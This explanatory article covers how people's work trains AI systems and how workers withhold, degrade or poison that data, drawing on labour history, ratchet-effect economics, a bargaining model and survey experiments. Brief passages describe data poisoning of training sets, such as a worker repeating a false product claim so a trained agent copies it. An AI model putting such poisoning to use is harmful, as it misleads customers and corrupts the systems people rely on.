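# Data strikes and deliberate sabotage by people whose work trains AI

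## How does people's work train AI, and how can they hold it back or spoil it?

AI systems learn much of what they can do from text that people have written, recordings of people at work, and people's judgements of a model's answers. These examples are called training data. The people who supply the data can also supply less of it, make it worse, or design it to give the model a particular fault. A data strike is an organised refusal to supply data, meant to press an organisation for a concession. Developers have reason to see such acts as a security risk, while workers and users may see them as a bargaining tool. Data leverage is the power that people have over an organisation because its models depend on their data.

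When an office worker files an expense claim, a recorder on her computer can capture how she opens the claims portal, picks out the receipts, checks the totals and submits the form. Her employer can use the recording to train a computer-use agent, a program that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Roytburg (2026) reported that Meta began collecting such recordings from its US staff in April 2026. Much of their value comes from details that nobody has written down. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how agents can learn from recorded office work, gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which does not specify which portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first. The worker's recording shows all three.

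Developers train a large model in stages, and the effect of a bad example depends on which stage it enters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Human work reaches these stages by four routes: recorded everyday work, paid demonstrations, labels and preference comparisons, and published work or user behaviour.

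### Recorded everyday work

Employees supply this data in the course of their jobs, and it usually enters at fine-tuning. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such data is processed. The study recruited people to record tasks on their own computers, but the same steps would apply to an employee's ordinary day. The recording tool captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the list of buttons and fields that an operating system provides to aids such as screen readers. One task can produce thousands of tiny events, so software merges them into larger actions, such as turning a run of key presses into a single act of typing. The software then pairs each action with the screen as it looked just before. For a mouse click, it uses the screen from before the pointer began to move, because a pointer already resting on the right button would show the model where to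 click.

Training on these pairs is imitation learning. The model receives the instruction I, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen s_i, and it assigns a probability P(a_i | I, s_0, a_0, …, s_i) to each possible next action a_i. Training then adjusts the model to make the action the person took more probable. This step doesn't test whether the action was sensible, so if the worker takes a pointless detour, the model learns that too.

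When a model learns by imitation, its mistakes can also compound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers shape models after pretraining, gives the classic analysis. Suppose a model departs from its teacher's choice with probability ε at each step, in situations the teacher has shown it. Over a task of L steps, the expected total error can grow in proportion to εL² rather than εL, because one wrong click can bring up a screen that no example covered, where another wrong click is more likely. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the error. This is a worst case, and Lambert warns that it applies to language models only as an analogy, but it helps explain why developers also let a model practise and correct it on its own mistakes.

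Developers train on only some of what they record. Wang and colleagues had a second model compare the screen before and after each step, and they did not train on steps that model judged wrong or redundant. The *Work2Skill* team discarded recordings that left out key operations or ended in an incorrect state. Everyday work is harder to filter this way. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) points out that knowledge workers' recordings run for long periods with no mark of where one task ends and the next begins. A developer may therefore have no obvious end result to check.

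Models learn little from clicks alone. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on about 27,000 recordings, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Their best model reached 45.0%, but it was larger, and its training recordings included reasoning that another model had written for each step.

A good recording can be useful even if no model is trained on it. In the *Work2Skill* method, an agent studies a recording and writes instructions, which other agents read before attempting the task. Using recordings of 64 office and everyday tasks, a little over two hours in total, the method raised four models' average scores on those tasks by between 4.67 and 10.54 points out of 100. So even if some workers hold back their knowledge, one colleague's complete recording of a task may be all the employer needs.

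### Paid demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, which a model learns to imitate. The office worker produces demonstrations as a by-product of the job, but companies also pay contractors to make them. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI laboratories, offered $100 an hour for narrated screen recordings of set tasks in its job listing *Office Suite Expert*. Terac's *Finance and Accounting Professionals* offered accounting staff a single payment of $45 to share their screens while doing routine work. Hürriyet Daily News described a woman in Chennai who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes so that companies can train household robots. She earns just over two dollars for an hour of video. Some contractors also hand over finished work. According to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to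 upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs.

Developers use these examples in fine-tuning or in mid-training, a broader stage just before it. A fine-tuning set is small compared with the text used in pretraining, so each bad example affects the model more, although the buyer also has more reason to inspect the data.

Demonstrations can now come from AI models as well as people. Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers to users' questions, except for some of the hardest problems. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that learned chiefly from agents' own attempts. Its developers built practice tasks, let agents try them and kept the attempts that succeeded. They used more than four million steps of this material in mid-training, then fine-tuned on long workflows that had passed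 automatic checks, and finished with reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. The method needs tasks whose results a machine can judge, and it reveals little about how a particular company handles, say, its expense claims. People's demonstrations therefore probably keep most of their value for company-specific procedures and for expert work where a correct result is hard to recognise.

### Labels and preference comparisons

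A labeler is a person paid to tag, rate, correct or write training examples. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a wide range of this work. One journalist corrected transcriptions and unnatural phrasing for xAI's chatbot Grok. Another checked AI-generated videos for Meta, looking for visual errors and inappropriate content. A third tagged images and text for a fee per task. Specialists earn more. RTÉ cites projects on Scale AI's Outlier platform that pay clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank models' answers.

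A tag or a correction usually serves as the right answer that a model should reproduce, so a wrong one teaches the wrong answer. Preference comparisons work less directly. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, a labeler's judgement reaches the final model in four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model until it can answer questions.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a labeler marks the better one. This judgement is a preference comparison.
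3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such comparisons. It learns to give any answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The labeler never sees the answers in the last step. Her judgement acts on them through the reward model, and so do her mistakes.

Random labeling errors weaken the signal that a reward model learns from. In the usual reward model, labelers prefer answer x to answer y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))), where r is an answer's score. If labelers prefer x 90% of the time, x scores about 2.2 higher than y. If one label in five then flips at random, the recorded preference for x falls to 74%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.0. When errors are consistent, the reward model learns the errors themselves. If many labelers always mark down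 answers that admit uncertainty, the model learns to score such answers lower, even on questions that no labeler saw. This can happen without ill will. Lambert lists a taste for long answers and for flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

AI models can also do this work in place of people. Lambert says one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. He adds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but low in bias, while AI judgements are low in noise but high in bias.

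### Published work and user behaviour

Writers, programmers and people who post on forums supply the text for pretraining, mostly without a contract and often without knowing it. One careless page has little effect because the rest of the text dilutes it. Pages written to plant a particular response are harder to dilute, since few other pages may address the same point. It is also late for this group to refuse. RTÉ reports that the large laboratories have already trained on most of the text on the public internet, and gives this as a reason they now want recordings of live work.

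Users supply data after a model's release. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures, and their developers fine-tune on the user's choice. Subtler signals include how long someone stays on a page and whether they repeat a question. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. In training, a false click acts like a wrong label, and the user who makes it has no instructions to follow and no pay to lose. Even a sincere click can give almost no information, as with a pair of ChatGPT answers, reproduced by Lambert, that are very close in content.

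### Withholding, degrading and poisoning

People can interfere with any of these routes in three ways, and customer-service work offers an example of each. Rest of World described a trainee at Concentrix, an outsourcing firm with about 100,000 staff in the Philippines, who said an AI program monitors each of his calls and checks his performance. Suppose an employer like this also used recordings of calls to train an automated agent.

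Withholding means supplying less data, or less of one's skill, than one could. The agent knows how to calm a furious customer and fix a double charge, but she keeps to the script and passes the difficult calls to a supervisor. The recordings of her calls are accurate but don't capture that know-how.

Degrading means knowingly supplying worse data than one could, without aiming for a particular effect on the model. A call-centre worker, for example, might give vague answers, file calls under the wrong heading and leave problems half solved. A model that imitates her becomes somewhat worse in general.

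Poisoning means supplying data designed to give the model a particular fault or behaviour. For example, a customer service worker might tell every customer who asks about one product that it has no guarantee, hoping that an automated agent trained on her replies will repeat the claim.

These categories overlap. An agent who reads out the script when she knows a better answer is both withholding her skill and producing a worse call. If the employer filters out every call that ends with an unsolved problem, her degraded calls never reach the model, and the employer loses data much as if she had withheld it. Poisoned records can be harder to catch this way, because a call that contains the false claim may still end with a satisfied customer.

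A bad label in paid labeling work harms the developer and whoever later uses the model, while a badly handled call in recorded work harms a customer the same day, and the monitoring program may mark the agent down for it. It is safer for her to hold back by only following the script, because an employer can hardly punish her for that.

### One record, several motives

A call-center agent whose recorded calls train an automated agent might tell a customer that a refund takes ten days when company policy promises five. She may be protesting, and her grievance need not concern AI. ThePrint found data annotators in Noida, near Delhi, who get thirty minutes for lunch and are reprimanded if they return a minute late. She may want the automated agent to perform badly so that the company keeps its staff. She may be cheating to earn more, if the company pays by the call and any confident answer ends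 the call sooner. She may have misremembered the policy. Or she may disagree with it, having learned from angry callers that refunds take ten days. In that last case, her answer is the most truthful one in the recordings, and a developer who filters it out makes the model worse.

Any of the five motives can lead to the same sentence for the same recording, and developers often can't tell from the data alone which motive was behind it. Preference comparisons raise the same difficulty, since two careful people can honestly prefer different answers. According to Lambert, whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as information is still an open question in the field.

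A motive to spoil the work also doesn't prove that a worker did so. The journalist who worked on Grok told the Reuters Institute that she had wondered, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" Her colleague at Meta often has the same thought. Neither described spoiling the work, and he spoke of needing a stable income. To learn why a record is bad, an investigator has to look beyond the record at how the company pays, when the errors began, how other agents answer the same question, and what the agent says when asked.

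## Why would someone hold back work that trains a replacement?

Workers held back their best work long before it could be used to train AI. They did so when they expected their employer to respond to high output by cutting pay rates or laying people off. Recording their work to train AI gives them another reason, because the AI may later do part of their job.

### Soldiering in the factory

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed and reorganised factory labour, complained in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that many workmen did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work. Americans called this deliberate slowness "soldiering". Taylor put some of it down to a natural wish to take things easy, but he thought most of it was a calculated effort by the men to keep "their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

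Employers had a set idea of what each class of worker should earn in a day. Suppose a machinist earns $2 a day by making 20 parts at 10 cents each. He finds a quicker method, makes 30 parts and takes home $3. His employer sees that the job can be done faster and cuts the price to 7 cents, so the machinist must make 29 parts to earn his old $2. Everyone who does the job after him is paid the lower price too. Older men therefore taught younger ones to work slowly, and put pressure on anyone who set a record. When Taylor became a gang boss, according to Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker*, one of his men warned that they would throw him over the fence if he tried to break the rates.

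Taylor wrote as a manager and relied largely on his own observation. He called the workers' fear of unemployment a fallacy, pointing out that cheap machine-made shoes had sold so well that the shoe trade employed more people than before. But a trade can grow while one worker's rate falls, and Taylor admitted that under ordinary management a man had to "soldier", or deliberately work slowly, to protect his own interests. He wanted managers to collect the know-how that workmen passed on by word of mouth and turn it into rules and formulas. In return, he said, the men could earn 30% to 100% more.

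Donald Roy, a sociologist who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s, found that soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, was still a daily habit. The men kept to a group limit on output, called the "bogey", and held back in other ways too. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) retells a scene from Roy's research in which a superintendent demands 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, the men laugh, and he can't help grinning too.

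Besides fearing a rate cut, Noble writes, machinists worked slowly because they wanted time to themselves, hoped to stretch out the work before a layoff, or disliked the management. Still, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) traced much of workers' distrust of incentive pay to past rate cuts and speed-ups.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this pattern the ratchet effect. Workers hold back because they foresee that good performance today will raise their employer's demands tomorrow. This happens when workers know better than their employer how fast a job can go, and the employer can't commit to keeping the rate unchanged. Gibbons (1986), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, proved that no pay scheme will stop a worker from restricting output if she has private information, the firm can't observe her effort, and neither side can commit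 to future behaviour.

A promise not to cut the pay rate may not be enough. Cardella and Depew (2016) point out in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that an employer can keep that promise and still move the worker to a different job or reclassify the job at a lower rate.

Restriction of output is hard to measure in a real factory because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew avoided this problem with an experiment at Texas Tech University, in which participants did a real task for piece-rate pay over two periods. Some had a fixed rate throughout, and their output showed how much people could produce without the threat of a rate cut. Others knew that their rate would fall in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they held back substantially. When the later rate depended on a whole group's output, the restriction almost disappeared,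 since each person could work at full speed and leave others to hold back. It returned when the group could talk before starting. People who had restricted their output were also less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Cardella and Depew describe an early experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability straight away. They also describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could get them a higher piece rate.

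### A tape of the machinist's skill

Taylor's machinists feared a record of how fast they worked. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a system that captured the motions of a lathe or milling machine on magnetic tape while a machinist made a part. Anyone could then play back the tape to make identical parts.

Noble (2011, first published 1984) explains in *Forces of Production* that the tape recording of a machinist's work even caught small adjustments made without thinking, such as allowances for wear. Engineers could erase mistakes, cut out pauses, and replay slow, careful work at high speed. One General Electric manager called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Its supporters expected it to let firms hire less skilled, cheaper operators.

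General Electric never really marketed record-playback. Large manufacturers chose numerical control, in which programmers work out the path of the cutting tool from a blueprint and the machine follows coded instructions. Noble argues that managers liked numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Noble says manufacturers also chose numerical control because record-playback couldn't cut the complex shapes that the US Air Force wanted, and because the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959.

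In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows disputed Noble's view that automation strips workers of skill. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, wrote that numerical control had the opposite effect in small shops. Fallows admired the history of the machines but thought the book overstated the harm to workers.

General Electric's engineers made the test recordings themselves and didn't tell the union about the project, so we can't tell from this history whether machinists would have spoiled the tapes. Machinists did hold back on the numerically controlled machines that came later. Noble often found the speed dials in a shop set uniformly to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, but then operators couldn't make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

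Record-playback also threatened machinists less than an AI might, because each tape made only one kind of part, and a machinist had to record a new tape for each new part. A 1968 British study, which Noble cites, found that machinists kept both their usual pay scale and control of the whole process only in shops that used record-playback or another system that they could program themselves. A model trained on many recordings may be able to do tasks that none of them shows, so a worker who supplies recordings can't count on being needed for the next job.

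### When an AI becomes the firm's fallback

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) combines survey experiments with a formal model of this problem. It defines "knowledge supply" as the part of a worker's skill that recordings capture and that could train an AI.

In one model, a firm and its workers deal with each other over two periods. In each period they first agree on wages, and then each worker decides how much of her knowledge to put into the job. Recordings of their work in the first period train an AI, which the firm owns and can use in the second.

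A firm can't tie a worker's wage to how much she reveals, because it doesn't yet know how she does the job and so can't specify in a contract which knowledge she must supply. The contract also can't set her future wage, because the firm can't guarantee her a job for life and she can't promise to stay.

Cullen and colleagues assume that each side of a wage bargain gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of what the deal adds. The worker's share is her bargaining weight, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Her skill, θ, is the output she can produce in one period. Without AI, an empty post produces nothing, so hiring her adds θ and she earns γθ.

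Once the firm has an AI, an empty post still produces A(k), the output the AI can produce after training on the workers' contributions k. This could also be the output of a low-skilled worker using the AI. Hiring the skilled worker now adds only the difference between her output and A(k), so her later wage is

w₂ = γ × max(θ − A(k), 0).

The wage can't fall below zero. If the AI produces as much as she does, her skill no longer earns her anything.

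In the first period, the worker has already agreed her wage w₁ when she decides how much to reveal. She chooses her own contribution to make this sum as large as possible:

w₁ − c(k) + ψ × γ × max(θ − A(k), 0).

Here c(k) is the cost of withholding, which is zero if she reveals everything, and ψ is the weight she puts on the future. ψ can exceed 1 if more is at stake later than now. Withholding is costly because it takes effort to avoid documentation, move conversations off monitored channels or work below one's ability. Cullen and colleagues also include contaminated data and poor documentation, so their model covers degrading as well as withholding. The model also treats knowledge revealed as equal to output, so a worker who reveals less produces less that day.

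### A worked example

In this example, a worker has a skill of 10, a bargaining weight of 0.5, and a weight of 2 on the future. If she reveals k units of knowledge, the AI can produce A(k) = 0.8k units. Withholding an amount h lowers her payoff by 0.1h².

Each extra unit she withholds makes the AI 0.8 units worse, which raises her later wage by 0.4. She gives her later wage double weight, so this gain is worth 0.8 to her. If she is withholding h units, the cost of withholding slightly more is 0.2h per unit, which reaches 0.8 when h is 4. She therefore withholds 4 units and reveals 6. The AI can then produce 4.8, and her later wage is 0.5 × (10 − 4.8) = 2.6. It would have been 1 if she had revealed everything, and 5 if there were no AI.

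Her first wage depends on what she and the firm would each get if it didn't hire her in the first period. With no recordings, each would get 5 in the second period, which counts as 10. Hiring her now adds 6 units of output, less 1.6 for the cost of withholding. They split the remaining 4.4 equally, so each ends up with 12.2. To reach that total, she needs a first wage of 8.6, which is more than she produces because the firm is also paying for recordings that will lower her wage later.

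The table compares this with two other cases. The totals count the later period twice and subtract any cost of withholding.

| Case | Knowledge revealed | First wage | Later wage | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| AI, and the worker doesn't foresee its effect | 10 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| AI, and the worker foresees its effect | 6 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

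A worker who doesn't know what the recordings are for and accepts the usual first wage loses 8, and the firm gains 8. If she does know, she and the firm each end up 2.8 worse off than with no AI. The AI is never as good as she is, so the firm still employs her in the second period, and the AI adds no output but changes how they divide the proceeds. Their combined loss of 5.6 is made up of 4 units of output lost in the first period and the 1.6 she spends on withholding.

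Closing either gap in the contract would prevent this loss. If the firm could require full disclosure, it would pay her 13 now and 1 later, and both sides would again end up with 15. If it could instead make a binding promise to pay her 5 later, she would have no reason to withhold anything.

Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker lose under a stricter set of conditions. Workers must be able to withhold everything at no disadvantage to themselves, each contribution must improve the AI, and the AI must never outperform any worker. Workers then reveal nothing, and first-period output falls to zero. The outcome can be better if withholding puts workers at a serious disadvantage or if the AI outperforms some of them. A worker whose recordings would help the firm in many other jobs might even gain, because the firm would pay her so much in the first period.

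### Why it matters what colleagues reveal

Now add a second worker, identical to the first, and an AI that copies whichever of them contributes more. The AI's output is 0.8 times that contribution.

Suppose one worker reveals 8. The other does best by also revealing 8. If she revealed less, she would lose more by withholding without making the AI any worse, because it would copy her colleague. If she revealed more, she would improve the AI and lower her own later wage by more than she gained from withholding less. The same holds at any level from 6 to 10, so each is an equilibrium, where neither worker gains by changing her level alone. Below 6, either worker would do better by revealing more.

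Both workers would be better off at 6 than at 10. With their first wages settled, the later wage minus the cost of withholding is worth 3.6 to each of them at 6 and 2 at 10. But if both are revealing everything, they can reach the better outcome only by agreeing to hold back together. The Texas Tech experiment suggests that talking to each other could help.

The second worker also weakens the first one's position in negotiating their first wages. If both reveal 6, the firm can build the same AI from either worker's recordings alone. It no longer has a reason to pay extra for them, so the first wage drops from 8.6 to 3.8. In this version, even though both workers hold back, each ends up with a total of 7.4, compared with 15 without AI, while the firm gets 34, compared with 30.

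Less skilled workers may have no reason to withhold. If a colleague reveals a skill of 10 and the AI can then produce work at level 8, a worker with a skill of 7 will earn nothing later whatever she does, so she may as well reveal everything and save herself the effort of hiding it. The most skilled workers have more to protect, and AI companies often request their recordings, according to Cullen and colleagues. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* warns managers that the employees whose expertise they most need may be the most aware of what they stand to lose.

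### Where the assumptions may fail

The ratchet effect depends on an employer not knowing how able its workers are. In *Labor as Capital*, the firm knows how much a worker can produce, but not how she does it. A call-centre manager may know that an agent settles nine complaints out of ten without knowing what she says to angry callers. The manager will probably notice if her results suddenly fall when the company starts training AI on recordings, which makes withholding more costly. In the one-worker example, doubling the cost of withholding to 0.2h² would lead the worker to reveal 8 instead of 6. The company may also have years of recordings from before the agent had any reason to hold back.

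Noble found that managers couldn't set pay rates, as they had hoped, by timing how long a numerically controlled machine took to run its program. Operators had to keep stepping in to correct for worn tools, uneven castings and programming errors.

Employers can sometimes make a promise that workers believe. *When Piece Rates Work*, a study of cotton spinning in Lancashire, describes how workers and firms negotiated lists of standard piece rates, which community standards enforced. Firms refrained from cutting the rates, and workers didn't hold back. The lists also gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques. Spinners could see at once if a firm departed from the list, but it may be harder for office workers to tell whether their recordings have influenced a later pay offer.

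The model also assumes that contributions can substitute for one another, so that each worker's recordings matter less when colleagues have already revealed a lot. This is plausible for call-centre agents who handle the same complaints, but less so when each person knows a different part of a procedure. If the AI in the two-worker example is limited by the lower contribution instead of copying the higher one, then in equilibrium one worker reveals 6 and the other reveals 10. The first worker's withholding protects both workers' wages, but only she bears the loss from it.

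A worker with other job offers has less reason to hold back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that competition almost stopped workers from restricting their output in experiments, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. If a rival company has no AI and would pay her full value, she can reveal everything to her current employer and then leave. She loses that protection if the rival can buy an AI trained on her recordings. Contractors who record demonstrations for AI laboratories are especially exposed, because a laboratory can sell the resulting model to every employer in their field.

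Finally, a worker has a financial reason to withhold work only if she cares about her future wage. In the single-worker example with a bargaining weight of 0.5, the number of units she withholds is twice the weight she gives the future, so she withholds 4 units if that weight is 2 and 1 unit if it is 0.5. Someone about to retire would withhold nothing. Neither would someone who has received notice and is leaving the occupation, although she may be angry enough to spoil the recordings anyway.

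## Do workers hold back when they learn what their work is used for?

Some workers do hold back. In experiments, people who learned that records of their work could train AI became less willing to share those records, and many turned down money for them. There is much less evidence that workers supply bad data.

### What workers say they would do

Cullen and colleagues' bargaining model predicts that workers will withhold knowledge to protect their later wages. They also tested how workers respond to learning about AI training. For their 2025 draft, they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of these workers thought they knew things their employers had never written down. More than 80% said this about dealing with clients, for example.

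Each participant watched one of two animated videos, assigned at random and about two minutes long. Both described AI that handles customer calls, files expense reports and makes slides. The treatment video also explained that an AI can learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them, while the control video didn't mention workers' data.

The researchers then asked participants how willing they would be to share their skills with their employer, and how they would behave if the employer monitored their work. For the first five items, the table gives the proportion who said they would be unwilling to do what is described. For the last three, it gives the proportion who said they would change their behaviour in that way.

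| Response | Control video | Treatment video |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Unwilling to share work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
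| Would do lower-quality work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% |

About 60% of the sample said their messages and prompts contained useful work information, and the researchers asked only those people the questions about messages and prompts.

Cullen and colleagues combined the first five answers into an index of withholding, which was 35% higher among people who saw the treatment video. The average participant refused about 13% of the requests in the control group and about 17% in the treatment group. When the five answers were analyzed separately, only the increase for written documentation was statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase for recorded demonstrations, which are the most direct way to train an AI to do a job, was the smallest of the five and could easily be due to chance.

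The last three answers concern what the researchers call "sandbagging", or holding back in everyday work. Their combined index rose by a little under a fifth, but the increase wasn't statistically significant either. Most of it came from people who said they would avoid monitored systems. The share who said they would do worse work, the answer closest to degrading the data, hardly changed.

The treatment video probably changed people's knowledge less than it could have. Afterwards, participants answered three questions about what kind of data would best train an AI for a particular job. The control group got 1.0 right on average and the treatment group about 1.6. Some people in the control group already knew that workers' data matters, and some in the treatment group still didn't, so fully informing someone who knew nothing could have a larger effect.

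Other features of the experiment could have exaggerated the effect. The treatment video also told viewers that employers own the data, and that an AI can keep using a worker's expertise after she leaves. Some viewers may have reacted more to those points than to the AI training itself. Among those who saw the video, the share who strongly disagreed that an employer should own recordings of their work rose from 5.8% to about 11%. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. And telling a researcher that you would refuse your employer's request carries none of the risk of actually refusing, which could lose you a promotion.

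### When refusing costs money

To test a choice with real consequences, Cullen and colleagues used the job all their participants had in common, answering surveys on Prolific. Companies already use AI to imitate survey respondents in market research, so the participants' answers could train an AI to replace them.

The researchers asked participants for permission to use their answers from that day's survey to develop such an AI. About 95% of the control group agreed, compared with 92% of those who had seen the treatment video. This difference was only marginally significant.

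The researchers also asked what payment each person would want for a 100-minute survey designed to train the AI. The control group asked for $49 on average and the treatment group for $63. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read a warning that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. With that warning, the averages were $37 and $42. Neither difference between the control and treatment groups was statistically significant. The lower prices after the warning fit the bargaining model's prediction that a worker can charge less for her recordings if a colleague's would serve the firm just as well.

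A later version of the paper, dated 30 March 2026, found a much stronger response. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus each for their past survey data. Of the people whose video explained that AI could train on records of their behaviour, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group. With about 485 people in each group, the gap of 16 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The informed group was also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

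Differences in design may explain why the 2026 experiment found a larger effect than the 2025 one. In 2025 the treatment video was about office and call-centre work, and participants had to apply its lesson to surveys themselves. The 2026 video told them directly that AI could train on their own survey responses. In 2025 the researchers asked for the answers people had just given that day and offered no extra money. In 2026 they asked for past survey data and offered $10 for it. The different requests could also explain why 25% of the control group refused in 2026, compared with 5% in 2025. Past data may reveal more about a person, and the $10 offer may have made people suspect that the data was valuable or sensitive.

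The 2026 result is the better evidence that people act on this information, because those who refused gave up money. Still, 59% of the informed group took the $10, and 41% refused. Judging by the control group, about 25% would have refused even without the explanation, perhaps because they cared about privacy. A survey-taker can also refuse a single request without upsetting a manager or falling behind on a day's work. Someone whose computer records everything she does would have to hold back repeatedly, and her employer might notice.

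### Sharing with a colleague or with an AI

A worker who refuses to share what she knows with an AI system might be unwilling to share it with anyone. To distinguish this general reluctance from an objection to AI, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, compared people's willingness to share the same kind of material with AI systems and with other professionals. They recruited 61 graduates working full-time in human resources, marketing, sales or management, and paid each $10 for a session of about an hour.

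Each participant worked through a difficult case from their own field. Those in human resources, for example, dealt with an employee who complained privately about her manager and asked them not to file the complaint. Participants wrote what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated co-workers. An AI model turned these responses into about 15 points of reusable knowledge, which participants could correct or remove.

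The researchers next asked participants to imagine that their organisation wanted to put the material into a shared repository. They told a randomly chosen group that AI systems would reuse it and told the rest that human professionals would. In the AI group, 23 of 30 people gave permission (76.7%), compared with 30 of 31 in the human group (96.8%).

A sample this small can detect a big difference but can't measure it precisely. The data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 3 to 38 percentage points. The result is also fragile. If just one more person in the AI group had agreed, the difference would have narrowly failed the usual test of significance, with a p-value of 0.053 instead of 0.026. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the recipient made no difference at all.)

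Song and colleagues got firmer evidence from a second decision, when they asked participants whether they would contribute to an actual public repository and told them that anything they shared would go into it. This time 18 of the 30 people in the AI group (60%) agreed, compared with 28 of the 31 in the human group (90%). The difference would not have been statistically significant if three more people in the AI group had agreed.

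People in the AI group also released less to the public repository, an average of 2.6 of the six types of material they could release, compared with 4.4 in the human group. Only 13 of the 30 people in the AI group released their written reasoning to AI systems, while 26 of the 31 in the human group released theirs to other professionals.

Participants' comments suggest that fear for their jobs was one reason among several. Five people in the AI group brought up the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. One of the five worried about a case where "you have trained AI to replace your functions". The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, averaging 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.1 in the human group. But the most common worry in both groups was that someone would use their knowledge out of context. Several people didn't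 want to pass on private conversations about employees, whoever would read them. About half of the human group mentioned the benefit to others as a reason to share, compared with about a quarter of the AI group. So part of the gap may reflect less enthusiasm for helping an AI rather than self-protection.

Song and colleagues described the AI recipient only in general terms, so participants might have pictured a model that trains on their material, an agent that looks it up when needed, or one that acts on it unsupervised. The experiment can't show which of these put people off. The researchers also point out that participants may have been unusually willing to share because they were in a paid study. At work, an employer may record people without asking.

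### What surveys count as sabotage

In April 2026, Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, reported that 29% of employees in a survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy (Writer, 2026). Among Generation Z employees, the youngest group in the survey, the figure was 44%. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in the US and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026.

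Writer defines sabotage broadly. Its announcement mentions entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, mentions people who tampered with performance reviews or deliberately did poor work to make AI look less effective. Few of these acts would damage the data that trains a model.

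| Act counted as sabotage | Probable effect on training data |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into public AI tools | May give an outside AI company more data |
| Using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved | Moves records of the work to another company |
| Refusing to use AI tools | Leaves fewer records of people using AI, but the employer can still record their other work |
| Opting out of AI training | None, if this means courses for staff |
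| Ignoring guidelines on AI use | Depends on the guideline |
| Tampering with performance reviews | None, unless a model trains on the reviews |
| Deliberately doing poor work | Degrades the data, if the employer records the work and trains on it |

Someone who pastes a confidential sales plan into a public chatbot may be putting her employer at risk, but she isn't keeping her knowledge from AI, and she may not be trying to harm anyone. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Only 29% admitted to sabotage, even though Writer gives entering such information as an example of sabotage. Either some people who did it don't consider it sabotage, or Writer asked about it differently in the two questions.

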